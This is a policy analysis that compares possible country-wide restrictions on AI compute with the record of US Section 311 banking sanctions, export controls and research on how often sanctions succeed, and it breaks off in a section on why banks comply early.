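# Country-wide restrictions on AI compute and the record of financial chokepoint sanctions

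## Background on Section 311 and AI compute

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, enacted in October 2001, lets the US Treasury find that a foreign bank or country is a "primary money laundering concern" and then restrict or close the accounts through which the banks concerned reach the US financial system. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) keeps a running list, *Special Measures for Jurisdictions, Financial Institutions, or International Transactions*, which includes five countries: Ukraine, Nauru, Burma, Iran and North Korea. The law does not freeze assets. It works because most banks that trade abroad need dollars, and a handful of US banks control access to the US financial system.

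AI compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. It is somewhat like access to US banks in that many people need it, few firms supply it, and nobody can replace it quickly. Writers on sanctions call such a product a chokepoint. The United States already limits which AI chips China may buy, and a government could go further and copy the Section 311 method by declaring a whole country high-risk and restricting compute for everyone in it. Judging that idea takes some knowledge of both AI compute and banking sanctions, and the banking sanctions are older and better documented.

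### How a dollar payment reaches a foreign bank

Dollar payments between US banks settle on the books of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A typical bank in Minsk or Baku does not have an account there, so it opens one at a large US bank that does. This is called a correspondent account, and the US bank is the correspondent and the foreign bank the respondent. *Correspondent banking* (2016), a report by CPMI, a committee of central banks, describes two basic parts of the arrangement, the accounts that respondents hold on the correspondent's books and the messages used to instruct the correspondent to credit or debit them.

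The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, gives a worked example. A Belarusian fertiliser producer sells to a customer in Azerbaijan and invoices in dollars. The Azerbaijani customer's bank has a dollar account at JPMorgan Chase; the Belarusian exporter's bank has one at Citibank. The payment then runs as follows:

1. JPMorgan takes the money out of the Azerbaijani bank's dollar account.
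2. JPMorgan pays Citibank through the Federal Reserve.
3. Citibank adds the money to the Belarusian bank's dollar account, and the Belarusian bank pays its customer.

Two US banks handle the payment even though the buyer, the seller and the fertiliser are all outside the United States. If Citibank closes the Belarusian bank's account, that bank has to find a bank outside the United States that still has dollar access and will pass its payments along. Each extra bank in the chain adds fees and compliance checks and ties up cash deposited in advance. It also adds credit risk, because the Federal Reserve no longer settles every step. The exporter could instead invoice in yuan or roubles if the customer agrees, or move to a different local bank if a suitable one exists.

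How much this hurts depends on the bank. Staff of the US Senate spent a year on the question before Congress passed Section 311, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Correspondent Banking* (2001) records that every foreign bank they interviewed expected to be unable to function without correspondents. Those were mostly offshore and shell banks, which kept nearly all their money in the accounts in question, so they mark the extreme. For a broader picture there is Matvos and Neiman (2026), in *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, who followed banks that Western governments sanctioned between 2021 and 2025. Among banks that reported any correspondent at all, the share with a dollar correspondent fell from 87% to 28% after sanctions. Those that kept dollar access typically needed about a third more links to reach banks in their main trading partners. (These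 were ordinary sanctions lists, which usually go further than Section 311, so the numbers are a guide to what losing correspondents does and not a measure of Section 311 itself.)

Two patterns in correspondent banking may well recur among compute suppliers and their customers. The first is nesting, in which a bank that has been cut off gets access through another bank's correspondent account. The Senate staff found foreign banks moving money through accounts that US banks had opened for other foreign banks, and the US banks rarely asked about it. The second is de-risking, in which correspondents drop more customers than the law requires because a small foreign bank brings in little profit and the penalty for a mistake is large. Matvos and Neiman found that in Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia, banks under no sanctions also lost Western correspondents.

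### Section 311 step by step

Section 311 (31 U.S.C. § 5318A) authorizes the Secretary of the Treasury to issue orders to US banks and other US financial firms. The Secretary has delegated this authority to FinCEN's director (FinCEN, 2024). The orders never go to the foreign target, which is affected only because its US correspondent banks must obey them.

First comes the finding. The Secretary must conclude that "reasonable grounds exist" for calling a country, a foreign bank, a class of transactions or a type of account a primary money laundering concern. Congress did not define that phrase. It did require the Secretary to consult the Secretary of State and the Attorney General beforehand, and it listed factors to consider. For a country, auditors at the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, counted seven in GAO's *USA Patriot Act* (2008):

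1. evidence that organised criminals, terrorists or weapons proliferators have done business there;
2. bank secrecy or special regulatory advantages for non-residents;
3. the quality of the country's bank supervision and anti-laundering laws, and of their administration;
4. the volume of financial transactions relative to the size of the economy;
5. whether credible international bodies describe the place as an offshore or secrecy haven;
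6. whether it has a treaty with the United States on sharing evidence, and how US investigators have fared in getting information from it;
7. the level of official corruption.

For a single bank, the Secretary considers three different factors: how much criminals use it for laundering, how much customers use it for legitimate business, and whether acting against that bank would be enough to guard against the danger. For a country, the Secretary considers legitimate business only at the next stage, when choosing what to do. This is a little surprising, since a country has far more legitimate business to harm.

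At that stage the Secretary must consult a longer list of officials, including the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the securities and derivatives regulators, and must weigh four matters: whether other countries are taking similar action, whether the measure would put US financial firms at a significant competitive disadvantage, how badly it would disturb the payment system or legitimate business, and what it would do for national security and foreign policy. The choice is among five "special measures", which the Secretary may combine or order in any sequence. FFIEC's *Special Measures* (2021), part of the manual that federal bank examiners use, sets them out in this order:

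1. US banks keep records or file reports on transactions involving the target, including who sent the money and who really owns it.
2. US banks take reasonable steps to learn who really owns any account in the United States that a foreigner holds and that involves the target.
3. US banks identify the people who use payable-through accounts, which are correspondent accounts that a foreign bank's own customers can draw on directly.
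4. US banks do the same for the customers whose payments pass through ordinary correspondent accounts.
5. Treasury forbids US banks to open or keep correspondent or payable-through accounts for banks that involve the target, or attaches conditions.

The first four measures produce information and leave the accounts open. The fifth closes them, and Treasury can add duties to prevent nesting, in which the target uses accounts held by a bank's other foreign clients. A US bank may have to warn those clients not to share their accounts with the target and take reasonable steps to detect it if they do. Treasury has not worked through the measures in order. All ten rules it proposed between 2002 and 2005 went straight to the fifth.

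The measures also differ in procedure. Treasury can impose measures one to four by order without first seeking comment, but it must propose a permanent rule at the same time, and the order lapses after 120 days unless Treasury has issued a final rule by then. The fifth measure requires a regulation from the start. FinCEN publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, takes written comments (for 30 days in the cases GAO studied), and then issues a final rule or withdraws the proposal.

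The law gives a foreign bank a hearing before any restriction takes effect, but in practice the proposed rule itself does the damage. GAO found that in every case it reviewed, US banks acted on the proposed rule immediately, although it did not yet bind them. One targeted bank lost a third of its deposits within three days, and a representative of another said it lost about 80% of its business. The law also sets no deadline for finishing a case. Treasury closed some in four or five months but took five years over another, and GAO suspected that Treasury had little incentive to hurry when the proposal already had the effect of a final rule.

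### What AI compute is and who supplies it

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel, which is most of the work of training or running a modern AI model. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and mounted right beside the processor, so that data can move between memory and processor at trillions of bytes per second. Without HBM, a fast processor is idle much of the time for lack of data. China makes HBM only in small volume.

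US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The measure belongs to entry 3A090 of the US control list, which covers advanced AI chips and which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it is working on. The 2 is there because a multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Take Nvidia's H100, the chip that powered much of the AI boom of 2023. On 16-bit numbers it can do about 495 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, and the answer comes out the same. (Nvidia's own brochures give speeds twice as high, on the assumption that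 the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. TPP ignores that trick.) For a machine with several chips, exporters add up the TPP of each one, as the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile shows, so a server with eight H100s comes to more than 126,000.

The H100-equivalent is a looser unit with the same purpose. To add up a mixed stock of chips, analysts divide each chip's performance by that of an H100, which is still the usual reference although newer chips have long outperformed it. Nvidia's H20, which the company cut down for the Chinese market to fit under the 2023 limits, has a TPP of about 2,400, or 0.15 H100-equivalents.

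The 0.15 figure is somewhat doubtful because the H20 has faster memory than the H100, and memory is often the bottleneck when a model is answering users. For that work, an H20 is worth a good deal more than 0.15 of an H100. Any estimate of lost compute in H100-equivalents has the same weakness, which matters more as developers use a larger share of their chips to run models.

A few firms dominate several stages of the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, with AMD a distant competitor, and Google and Amazon design their own. Few of these firms own a chip factory. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the leading designs, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three firms supply nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In China, Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC is the main manufacturer. Many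 users rent time on chips instead of buying them, an arrangement known as remote access. They rent from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, or from smaller specialists, and the data centre can be in another country.

Renting is the part of the compute business most like a correspondent account, because both are continuing services that the supplier can end in an afternoon. A government that copied Section 311 could therefore cut off rented compute about as quickly as a US bank closes an account. A ban on chip sales would hurt the target only as its existing chips aged and its competitors' stock grew, because chips already sold keep working for years and can be resold.

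### Export controls and Country Group D:5

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them for most commercial products, including chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced controls on advanced AI chips for China and on goods for Chinese supercomputers. BIS justified them by citing China's military modernisation and its policy of "military-civil fusion", which uses civilian technology to support the armed forces. It has revised the rules repeatedly since.

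BIS can apply a control to named companies, through a blacklist called the Entity List, or to whole countries, which it sorts into groups. Countries in Group A face the lightest restrictions. Group D contains countries that raise particular concerns, and its fifth column, D:5, lists those under a US arms embargo. China is in D:5, and the law firm Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* also lists Afghanistan, Iraq, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela.

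D:5 is the closest thing in export law to a Section 311 country finding, but countries get on and off it differently. When the White House ended the arms embargo on Cambodia in October 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed Cambodia from D:5 as a "conforming change", for reasons unrelated to its chips or data centres. Several of the seven factors in Section 311 are faults that a government could fix by passing and enforcing a banking law, but a country on D:5 has no equivalent list of fixes that would restore its access to compute.

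A country-wide limit on compute could both slow the target's AI development and speed up its production of its own chips, though people often argue as if it could do only one. The target might have less compute for some years and a stronger chip industry afterwards. The dispute would then be over how many years the shortage would last and how much those years matter. In the four heavily sanctioned countries that Matvos and Neiman examined, banks that had escaped sanctions similarly turned to an alternative, the yuan, as their dollar connections shrank. But these banks could use a payment network that China had already built, whereas a country cut off from Nvidia and TSMC would have to build most of the replacement itself.

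## Deciding what a restriction is for

Suppose a government restricts another country's access to AI compute. Five years later, that country's leaders have not changed any policy, its AI developers are a year behind where they would otherwise be, and its chip industry has grown. Whether the restriction worked depends on what the government wanted from it, but people often argue about sanctions without first establishing their goal. Published success rates for sanctions range from about 4% to over 50%, and much of the variation comes from researchers counting different outcomes as success.

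### Coercing, constraining and signalling

Biersteker and van Bergeijk's *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* separates three goals that public debate tends to run together. Sanctions can be meant to coerce the target into changing its policy, for instance by holding an election or handing over a suspect. They can be meant to constrain the target, leaving it less able to carry out the policy by raising its costs or forcing it to find new suppliers. They can also be meant to signal to the target, or to others who might copy it, that it has broken a norm, and those imposing the sanctions show they are serious by bearing some of the cost themselves.

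One measure can serve more than one of these purposes. A freeze on a terrorist financier's assets may persuade the financier to stop, and if it doesn't, the group still has less money. Section 311 also does both, since a country can hope to get off the list by fixing its banking law but stays cut off in the meantime.

Coercion works only if the target's leaders give way, and they may think their policy worth almost any hardship. A constraint doesn't depend on their agreement, and fails only if they find another supplier or learn to do without.

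US chip controls are mainly a constraint. The military reasons that BIS gave for them in 2022 are reasons to keep chips from certain users, and China, as a D:5 country, has no list of steps that would restore its access. Iacoviello (2025), an economist at the US Federal Reserve, writes in *International Economic Sanctions* that there is little expectation that Washington will lift its limits on chip-making technology in the foreseeable future, whatever Beijing does. Iacoviello regards this as a weakness, because a target that expects no relief has no incentive to comply and will spend its money on adaptation and evasion instead. That seems right about coercion. It is also a real drawback for a constraint, since the target has every reason to build its own chips, but the constraint can still be worthwhile if the target adapts slowly.

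The goal also affects how a government should announce the measure. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that threats change behaviour more often than sanctions already in force. They also argue that sanctions have the most effect when the target does not expect them, because a target with warning will stockpile and find other suppliers. For compute, these points conflict. A bank cannot stockpile access to a correspondent account, but a cloud company can stockpile chips, so a public threat to cut off chips encourages it to buy as many as possible first. A government that wants to coerce should still make the threat, but one that wants to constrain should probably keep quiet until the rule is ready.

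(A government could of course impose a constraint and later offer to relax it in exchange for something. It would then be giving up the constraint to buy the concession, and it ought to know beforehand which of the two it values more.)

### How often sanctions work

The figure people quote most often is one third. It comes from a long-running project at the Peterson Institute, a think tank in Washington. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, collected 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000 and gave each one two marks out of four. One mark was for how far the sender, meaning the country behind the sanctions, got what it wanted. The other was for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two marks and called a product of nine or more a success. On that method 70 of 204 observations succeeded, or 34%. (There are more observations than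 cases because some cases had two goals or several phases.)

A score of nine means only that the sender got part of what it wanted and the sanctions helped modestly. The success rate also varies with the size of the demand. Senders succeeded in 22 of 43 observations when they wanted something modest, such as the release of a political prisoner, but in 25 of 80 when they wanted regime change and in 4 of 19 when they wanted to stop a minor military adventure.

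Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, went back over the previous edition of the same project, which listed 115 cases and 40 successes. Pape, a political scientist, accepted five of the 40. That is about 4%, or nearer 5% if one also takes out of the total the six cases that Pape thought were not sanctions at all. The 35 rejected successes break down as follows:

- In 18 cases force decided the outcome. Six targets conceded nothing before military defeat, seven gave way to a military threat, and in five a foreign-backed coup removed the government.
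- In 8 cases the target made no meaningful concession.
- 6 cases were ordinary trade disputes.
- In 3 cases Pape could not tell what had caused the result.

Some of these corrections are hard to dispute. Indian troops conquered Hyderabad in four days in 1948, and in the 1925 case against Greece the League of Nations rejected economic sanctions in favour of a show of naval force. Rhodesia is more debatable. Its white minority government held out for 14 years after sanctions began in 1965, and Pape attributes its fall to the guerrilla war. Hufbauer and colleagues still scored the case 12 out of 16 ten years after Pape's article.

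The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Pape asks whether sanctions can achieve their goals alone, as a substitute for force, while Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions helped. The second question is closer to the one facing a government that plans to use compute limits alongside diplomacy and other controls. Pape also re-examined only the successes, so their number could only fall. Some of the 75 failures might have looked more successful under the same scrutiny.

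But neither number is much use for judging compute restrictions, because Pape counts only sanctions meant to change a government's political behaviour by making its economy as a whole poorer. Pape uses the term "strategic embargo" for denying an adversary specific critical goods to prevent or delay improvements in its military capabilities, and excludes such embargoes because they are not conditional on anything the target does. A compute restriction like the present American one would therefore not be counted as either a success or a failure.

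Researchers at the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, who study United Nations sanctions, grade coercion, constraint and signalling separately. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that, by the consortium's standards, sanctions succeeded in coercing 10% of the time and in constraining or signalling 27% of the time. One would expect such a gap if constraint does not need the target's consent. But the figures come from a few dozen episodes, so the 10% represents only a handful. UN sanctions also bind every member state, and many of the targets were rebel groups, terrorist networks or poor countries at war. A compute restriction on China by the United States and some allies would have fewer participants and a far stronger target, so 27% is probably too high a forecast.

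The largest collection is the Global Sanctions Data Base, with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Its compilers take both the goal and the outcome from official documents and announcements, according to *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024). In 455 cases, governments said they were defending human rights. About 40% of these ended in full or partial success, 15% in failure and 5% in a negotiated settlement, and 40% are still in force. Roughly two in three of the finished cases therefore succeeded, about double the Hufbauer rate. Sanctions meant to change a specific policy or destabilise a regime failed more often. Slowing a rival's technology is not among the database's nine categories of goal, so a compute restriction would presumably go under "other".

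In the same data, many sanctions end quickly and a few last for decades. Of the sanctions imposed in the 1950s, 5.4% are still in force. The ones that have ended lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for ended sanctions from the 2010s. The difference is poor evidence that sanctions are getting shorter, because a sanction from 2018 that will run for 20 years is not yet in the average. Longer sanctions are associated with failure, at least when the aim is coercion. In the cases that Hufbauer and colleagues collected, successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failures 8.4. This is partly because targets adjust and partly because governments dislike admitting failure and leave the sanctions on.

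### Threats that work and governments that mark themselves

If a government threatens sanctions and the target gives way, most datasets contain no sanction. The cases that remain are mostly targets that had already decided to hold out, which makes sanctions look weaker than they are. Felbermayr and colleagues report that when researchers counted threats as well as sanctions in force, targets changed their policies in over half the cases. (Hufbauer and colleagues included some threats too, but far from all.)

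Governments can also distort the record, because they choose which goal to announce and the Global Sanctions Data Base often relies on their own statements to judge whether they reached it. Officials who want to lift a sanction for other reasons can declare that it succeeded. Felbermayr and colleagues advise caution about declarations of success that come after many years, and add that the stated goal may hide another one, such as protecting a domestic industry.

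The missing threats matter less for compute, because the figure of over half describes targets that gave in to a demand, and constraining a rival involves no demand. The self-marking matters more. If officials say only that they want to constrain a rival's AI, almost any outcome can pass for success, because nobody can observe how far the rival would have got without the restriction. Pape made a similar complaint about scholars who credit a sanction merely for hurting the target, since no sanction could ever fail by that standard.

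### What to compare a compute restriction with

The sanctions most similar to a compute restriction are the strategic embargoes that Pape excluded. Hufbauer and colleagues include them in a category for impairing an adversary's military potential, in which they count 9 successes in 29 observations (31%). That rate is of little use by itself because the category also contains the blockades of the two World Wars, but some individual cases are informative.

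CoCom was the committee through which the United States and its allies limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Hufbauer and colleagues judge that denying critical components and technology held back particular Soviet and Chinese weapons systems, and that broader sanctions harmed the two economies far less than the countries' own mismanagement.

Other sanctions have aimed to stop countries from building nuclear weapons. American threats helped dissuade South Korea and Taiwan, allies that relied on the United States, in the 1970s. India and Pakistan built bombs anyway, and North Korea and Iran continued their programmes. Hufbauer and colleagues count all four as failures because the targets did not give up, yet they write that the denial of key components has "no doubt added years" to each programme. They do not estimate how many years, or explain how one would find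 out. Such a delay is very nearly the result that supporters of compute restrictions hope for.

So the right reference class is probably the handful of technology embargoes on capable states, which is too few to give a reliable percentage. The comparison is also imperfect, because a bomb programme has a recognisable end point when the first device works, whereas AI developers need more compute every year, and a one-year lead can later shrink or grow.

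The severity of sanctions is usually measured by the damage to the target's economy. Felbermayr and colleagues conclude that targets' losses are large and often long-lasting, though they vary a great deal, while senders' losses are usually small and short-lived. They also warn that an estimate of lost trade can be off by more than half if it ignores how sanctions change both sides' dealings with third countries. Economic loss is a sensible measure when the aim is coercion, because the loss is what should change the target's mind. Leaving out the extreme case of Iraq, Hufbauer and colleagues found an average cost to the target of 3.3% of national income in successful cases and 1.6% in failures.

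Lost GDP is a poor measure of what a restriction on compute achieves. The Kiel Institute's *Effectiveness of sanctions*, which summarises research on data since 1920, gives the rule of thumb that if sanctions cover trade worth 1% of a country's GDP, GDP falls by 0.3 percentage points on average over five years. Serious damage starts only when they cover about 10% of GDP, or roughly a third of an industrialised country's foreign trade, though small or poor countries with few trading partners can lose far more. If a restriction stopped China from buying $50 billion of AI chips a year, in an economy of roughly $20 trillion, it would cover 0.25% of GDP, and the rule of thumb gives a loss of less than a tenth of a percentage point. No government would change a policy it cared about to avoid a loss that small. But the GDP figure would be about the same whether the missing chips held up the country's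 AI developers badly or hardly at all.

Conversely, a government under broad sanctions may shield a few firms it considers essential, so that the economy shrinks while the AI programme carries on. Pape uses "economic warfare" to mean weakening an adversary's economy in order to weaken its armed forces, and he measures it by the change in military production. The equivalent measures for a compute restriction would be how much less compute the target has than it would have had without the restriction, and how much later its developers reach a given level of ability.

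### A year's delay, scored under each goal

The restriction in the opening example changed no policy and delayed the target's AI developers by a year. That result can be graded with the marking scheme that the Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019) publishes. For each goal, researchers grade the outcome from 1 to 5 and the contribution of the sanctions from 0 to 5. If the contribution is 3 or more, an outcome of 4 or 5 makes the sanctions "effective" and an outcome of 3 makes them "mixed". Everything else is "ineffective". The table assumes that the restriction was the main cause of the delay, which would give it a contribution of at least 4 for constraint.

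| Goal | What the researchers look for | Outcome grade | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce | A change in the target's policy | 1 | Ineffective |
| Constrain | Higher costs, delay or a forced change of strategy | 3 | Mixed |
| Signal | A clearly stated norm, and a target that others shun for breaking it | 2 if the norm is vague, 3 or more if it is clear and other countries join in | Anything from ineffective to effective |

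The one-year delay doesn't affect the first or last verdict. It scores a 3 for constraint because the scheme lists delay at that level, and a delay of a month or ten years would score the same. A 4 requires some change of strategy and a statement that the target may be in difficulty, so a Chinese executive's complaint about chip shortages could change the verdict from "mixed" to "effective" even if the developers' lag stayed the same.

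The growth of the chip industry complicates the scoring. The consortium gives a contribution of 0 when sanctions strengthen the target or lead it to do more of what they were supposed to prevent. If the target eventually had more compute than it would have had without the restriction, the verdict on constraint would fall to "ineffective", even though the restriction had caused a delay at first. The rating could therefore change from partial success in the third year to failure in the tenth.

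Under the method of Hufbauer and colleagues, the result depends on one point in the outcome score. Suppose they judged that the goal was to impair the target's potential. If they scored the delay as a "positive outcome" (3) and the sanctions' contribution as substantial (3), the product would be 9, a success. If they scored the delay as "unclear but possibly positive" (2), even a decisive contribution (4) would give 8, a failure. The Global Sanctions Data Base would record no outcome until somebody lifted the restriction.

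A government could avoid most of this by writing down in advance how long a delay it wants, by what date, and in whose programmes. The last is easy to overlook because a country-wide limit affects every developer. Officials who kept to BIS's military reasons would have to judge the limit by the delay to military AI, and a year's delay to a commercial chatbot would count only to the extent that the army had a use for the chatbot.

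## The record of countries designated under Section 311 or put on the grey list

Treasury officials told GAO that they wanted two things from Section 311: to cut dangerous banks off from the US financial system (constraint) and to get foreign governments to tighten their laws (coercion). Treasury has been much better at constraint. It has designated five countries as primary money laundering concerns. Ukraine and Nauru changed their laws and had their designations lifted, while Burma, Iran and North Korea are still designated.

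These five cases alone are weak evidence of what a designation does, because there are so few and because Burma, Iran and North Korea were already under heavy US sanctions. More evidence comes from the several dozen individual firms that Treasury has designated, some of which collapsed within weeks. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, also keeps a "grey list" of countries that fall short of those standards, and the list has included enough countries for statistical work.

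### The five countries

Three of the five cases, Ukraine, Nauru and Burma, began when FATF called for action and Treasury responded with a designation. In 2000 FATF began naming countries with weak controls, and it asked its members to take countermeasures against those that did not reform. Treasury officials told GAO that the United States had no real countermeasure to apply until Congress passed Section 311. The dates below come from FinCEN's list.

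| Country | Finding | Measure | Final rule | What the government did | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | December 2002 | One or more of measures 1–4 planned, none imposed | None | Passed an anti-laundering law | Withdrawn April 2003 |
| Nauru | December 2002 | Fifth measure proposed April 2003 | None | Abolished its offshore banks | Withdrawn April 2008 |
| Burma | November 2003 | Fifth measure | April 2004 | Reformed enough for FATF by 2006; the military stayed in power | In force |
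| Iran | November 2011 | Fifth measure | October 2019 | Promised some reforms and left them unfinished | In force |
| North Korea | May 2016 | Fifth measure | November 2016 | Went on testing nuclear weapons | In force |

Ukraine's case ended the quickest. Its parliament passed a law, its government promised to carry it out, FATF dropped its call for countermeasures, and Treasury withdrew the finding after less than four months without ever proposing a rule. It is uncertain how much Section 311 contributed to such reforms. Officials in Ukraine, Latvia and Macau did not dispute that US action had led to stronger laws, but some told GAO that their governments had already started the reforms or had responded at least as much to FATF. FATF speaks for dozens of governments, so the United States might have achieved less by acting alone.

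Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, had licensed hundreds of offshore banks, most of them with no office there. On the day Treasury lifted Ukraine's Section 311 designation, it proposed to bar Nauru's banks from US correspondent accounts. Nauru abolished the offshore banks. FATF had cleared every country on its list by 2006 (Case-Ruchala and Nance 2020, *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*), but Treasury did not withdraw its proposal until April 2008. When GAO asked about Nauru's case and two others that were still open, senior officials in one Treasury office did not know about them, and officials in another knew but thought someone else was responsible for closing them.

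When Treasury designated Burma under Section 311 in 2003, its stated reasons were that the country lacked basic anti-money-laundering laws and that its central bank had no rules on the subject. Burma then did enough to satisfy FATF, but Washington's main objection was to the military government, and the Section 311 rule is still in force more than 20 years later. Treasury relaxed it in 2016, during Burma's brief period of civilian government, by issuing an exception that let US banks hold accounts for Burmese banks again.

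Iran and North Korea did not reform in this way, and passing a banking law would not have satisfied the United States in either case. Iran agreed to a plan with FATF in 2016 but never finished it, and North Korea tested its largest nuclear device the year after its designation.

### What a designation added to other sanctions

For three of the five countries, the ban on correspondent accounts was nearly redundant when it came. The United States had forbidden its firms to provide financial services to Burma four months before the finding. It had closed the last general route for Iranian payments through US banks in 2008, and it had banned most dealings with North Korea in March 2016, two months before Treasury acted. Treasury took eight years to finalize its proposed rule on Iran, and it probably would not have waited so long if the rule had mattered much.

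The designations added a duty to guard against nesting and gave banks in third countries, which US sanctions did not always bind, an official reason to stay away.

The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*. They used monthly counts of customer payments sent over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to instruct one another, from 2004 to mid-2014. Iran and North Korea were the only countries in the data against which FATF had called for active countermeasures. The authors estimate that these countries sent roughly 30% fewer payments as a result and received roughly 40% fewer. (They rounded up from a logarithmic model. An exact conversion gives 25–28% and 33–37%.)

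That estimate cannot be attributed to countermeasures alone. The sample is only two countries, both were under other sanctions at the time, and SWIFT itself disconnected many Iranian banks in 2012, which would have cut the number of SWIFT messages whatever FATF did. The estimate is also very sensitive to the method. Without an adjustment for each country's own trend, the estimated falls are 70% and 87%.

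### Banco Delta Asia and ABLV

Treasury hurt North Korea more by designating a small bank in Macau than by designating North Korea itself. In September 2005 it designated Banco Delta Asia, which had handled payments for North Korean customers, and proposed the fifth measure. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and Macau's government put its own managers into the bank and froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. GAO reports that one bank lost a third of its deposits in three days. It does not name the bank, but its auditors interviewed targeted banks only in Macau and Latvia, so Banco Delta Asia is a likely candidate.

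Treasury officials later said that some two dozen financial institutions around the world had cut back or ended their business with North Korea, although the proposal concerned one bank in Macau and bound nobody outside the United States. North Korea refused to continue talks on its nuclear programme until it got its $25 million back, and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. In early 2007 Washington agreed to the return of the money as part of a deal under which North Korea would shut down a reactor.

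After Treasury issued its final rule against Banco Delta Asia in March 2007, commercial banks refused for months to handle the return of the money, even though the US government wanted them to. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed the money on to Russia's central bank that June. North Korea shut the reactor in July and restarted its programme two years later. The case is probably the best example of Section 311 creating bargaining leverage, and also of a government being unable to end the pressure when it wanted to.

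The bank itself spent 13 years under the rule. It challenged the designation in court, and Treasury lifted it in August 2020 (Williams 2023, *Behind the Scenes, US Officials Wield Patriot Act Power*).

Treasury proposed the fifth measure against ABLV, Latvia's third-largest lender, on 13 February 2018, accusing the bank of making money laundering part of its business. Customers pulled out their deposits, and before the end of the month the European Central Bank declared that ABLV was failing or likely to fail. This happened before the bank could contest the proposal, and Treasury never needed a final rule.

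In 2005 Treasury designated two Latvian banks, Multibanka and VEF Banka. A Treasury official told GAO that the Latvian government then worked closely with the US embassy on the problems behind the findings, and GAO listed the case among those in which a government had strengthened its laws. Thirteen years later a bigger Latvian bank collapsed over the same sort of accusation. This may be an example of what Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2016), in *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows*, call the "false friend effect", in which a country enacts what the list requires while the business that got it listed continues.

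FBME, which operated mainly in Cyprus, also went to court and won two injunctions that delayed its final rule from 2014 to March 2016. The owners of Banca Privada d'Andorra sued over a designation that rested on suspicious transactions the bank itself had reported, and lost on appeal in 2017. By then the outcome made little difference to either bank, and Williams describes both as defunct. Lawyers for other targets had warned GAO's auditors a decade earlier that a long wait between the proposed and final rules can leave a bank too weak to afford a lawsuit.

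### The tally to 2023, and what Treasury has done since

By Williams's count, Treasury had proposed 26 designations under Section 311 by March 2023, finalised 10 and rescinded 17. These figures overlap because Treasury can finalise a designation and later rescind it. Readers can rebuild the count from the entries on FinCEN's list.

- Five of the 26 are a single case. First Merchant Bank, in northern Cyprus, appears once for itself and once for each of four affiliates.
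- Thirteen of the 17 rescissions closed cases that never reached a final rule, Ukraine and Nauru among them.
- The other four lifted final rules against banks: two in Burma, one in Latvia, and Banco Delta Asia. No country has ever got out from under a final rule.

Some of the 17 rescissions were successes, but others were administrative and don't show that the target reformed. Treasury dropped its case against Banca Privada d'Andorra in 2016, and the bank no longer exists. In another case, officials spent several months of 2007 finding out whether the restricted banks were still in business, then another nine months withdrawing the proposal.

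The count also leaves out cases that Treasury settled quietly, as counts of sanctions generally leave out threats that worked. Williams, citing an anonymous source, reports that officials had begun preparing a case against the Congolese branch of BGFIBank, a lender based in Gabon, after leaked documents linked it to accounts for Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. They persuaded the bank to reform instead, partly because they feared destabilising the Congolese economy, and it reportedly did well in later independent audits.

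Treasury has been busier since 2023, though only against firms and types of transaction. It proposed a rule on cryptocurrency mixing, which hides where digital money came from, in October 2023, and issued a final rule against Al-Huda Bank in July 2024. The FinCEN list then has these entries for 2025 and 2026:

- Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate: proposed in May 2025 and final that October.
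- CIBanco, Intercam and Vector, three Mexican financial firms: orders in June 2025, under a separate law aimed at fentanyl money.
- A group of Mexican gambling establishments: November 2025.
- MBaer Merchant Bank, in Switzerland: February 2026.
- H-Pay Service: June 2026.

No country has joined the list in ten years. One reason may be that Congress has given Treasury faster ways to hit a single firm. Treasury didn't have to propose a rule before issuing its orders against the Mexican firms, or before its January 2023 order, under a 2021 law on Russian money laundering, against the Russian cryptocurrency exchange Bitzlato. Another is that closing correspondent accounts does nothing to a business that doesn't use them. FinCEN's acting director, Himamauli Das, made that point about cryptocurrency when a congressman asked why Treasury needed a sixth measure.

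### Why banks leave before they have to

US banks tend to comply with a proposed Section 311 rule at once, without waiting for the final rule. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that, among anti-money-laundering rules, this seemed to happen only with Section 311. Banks act early in part because a final rule gives them little time to comply, and because their supervisors already expect them to consider public information, including a Section 311 finding, when they judge a client's risk.

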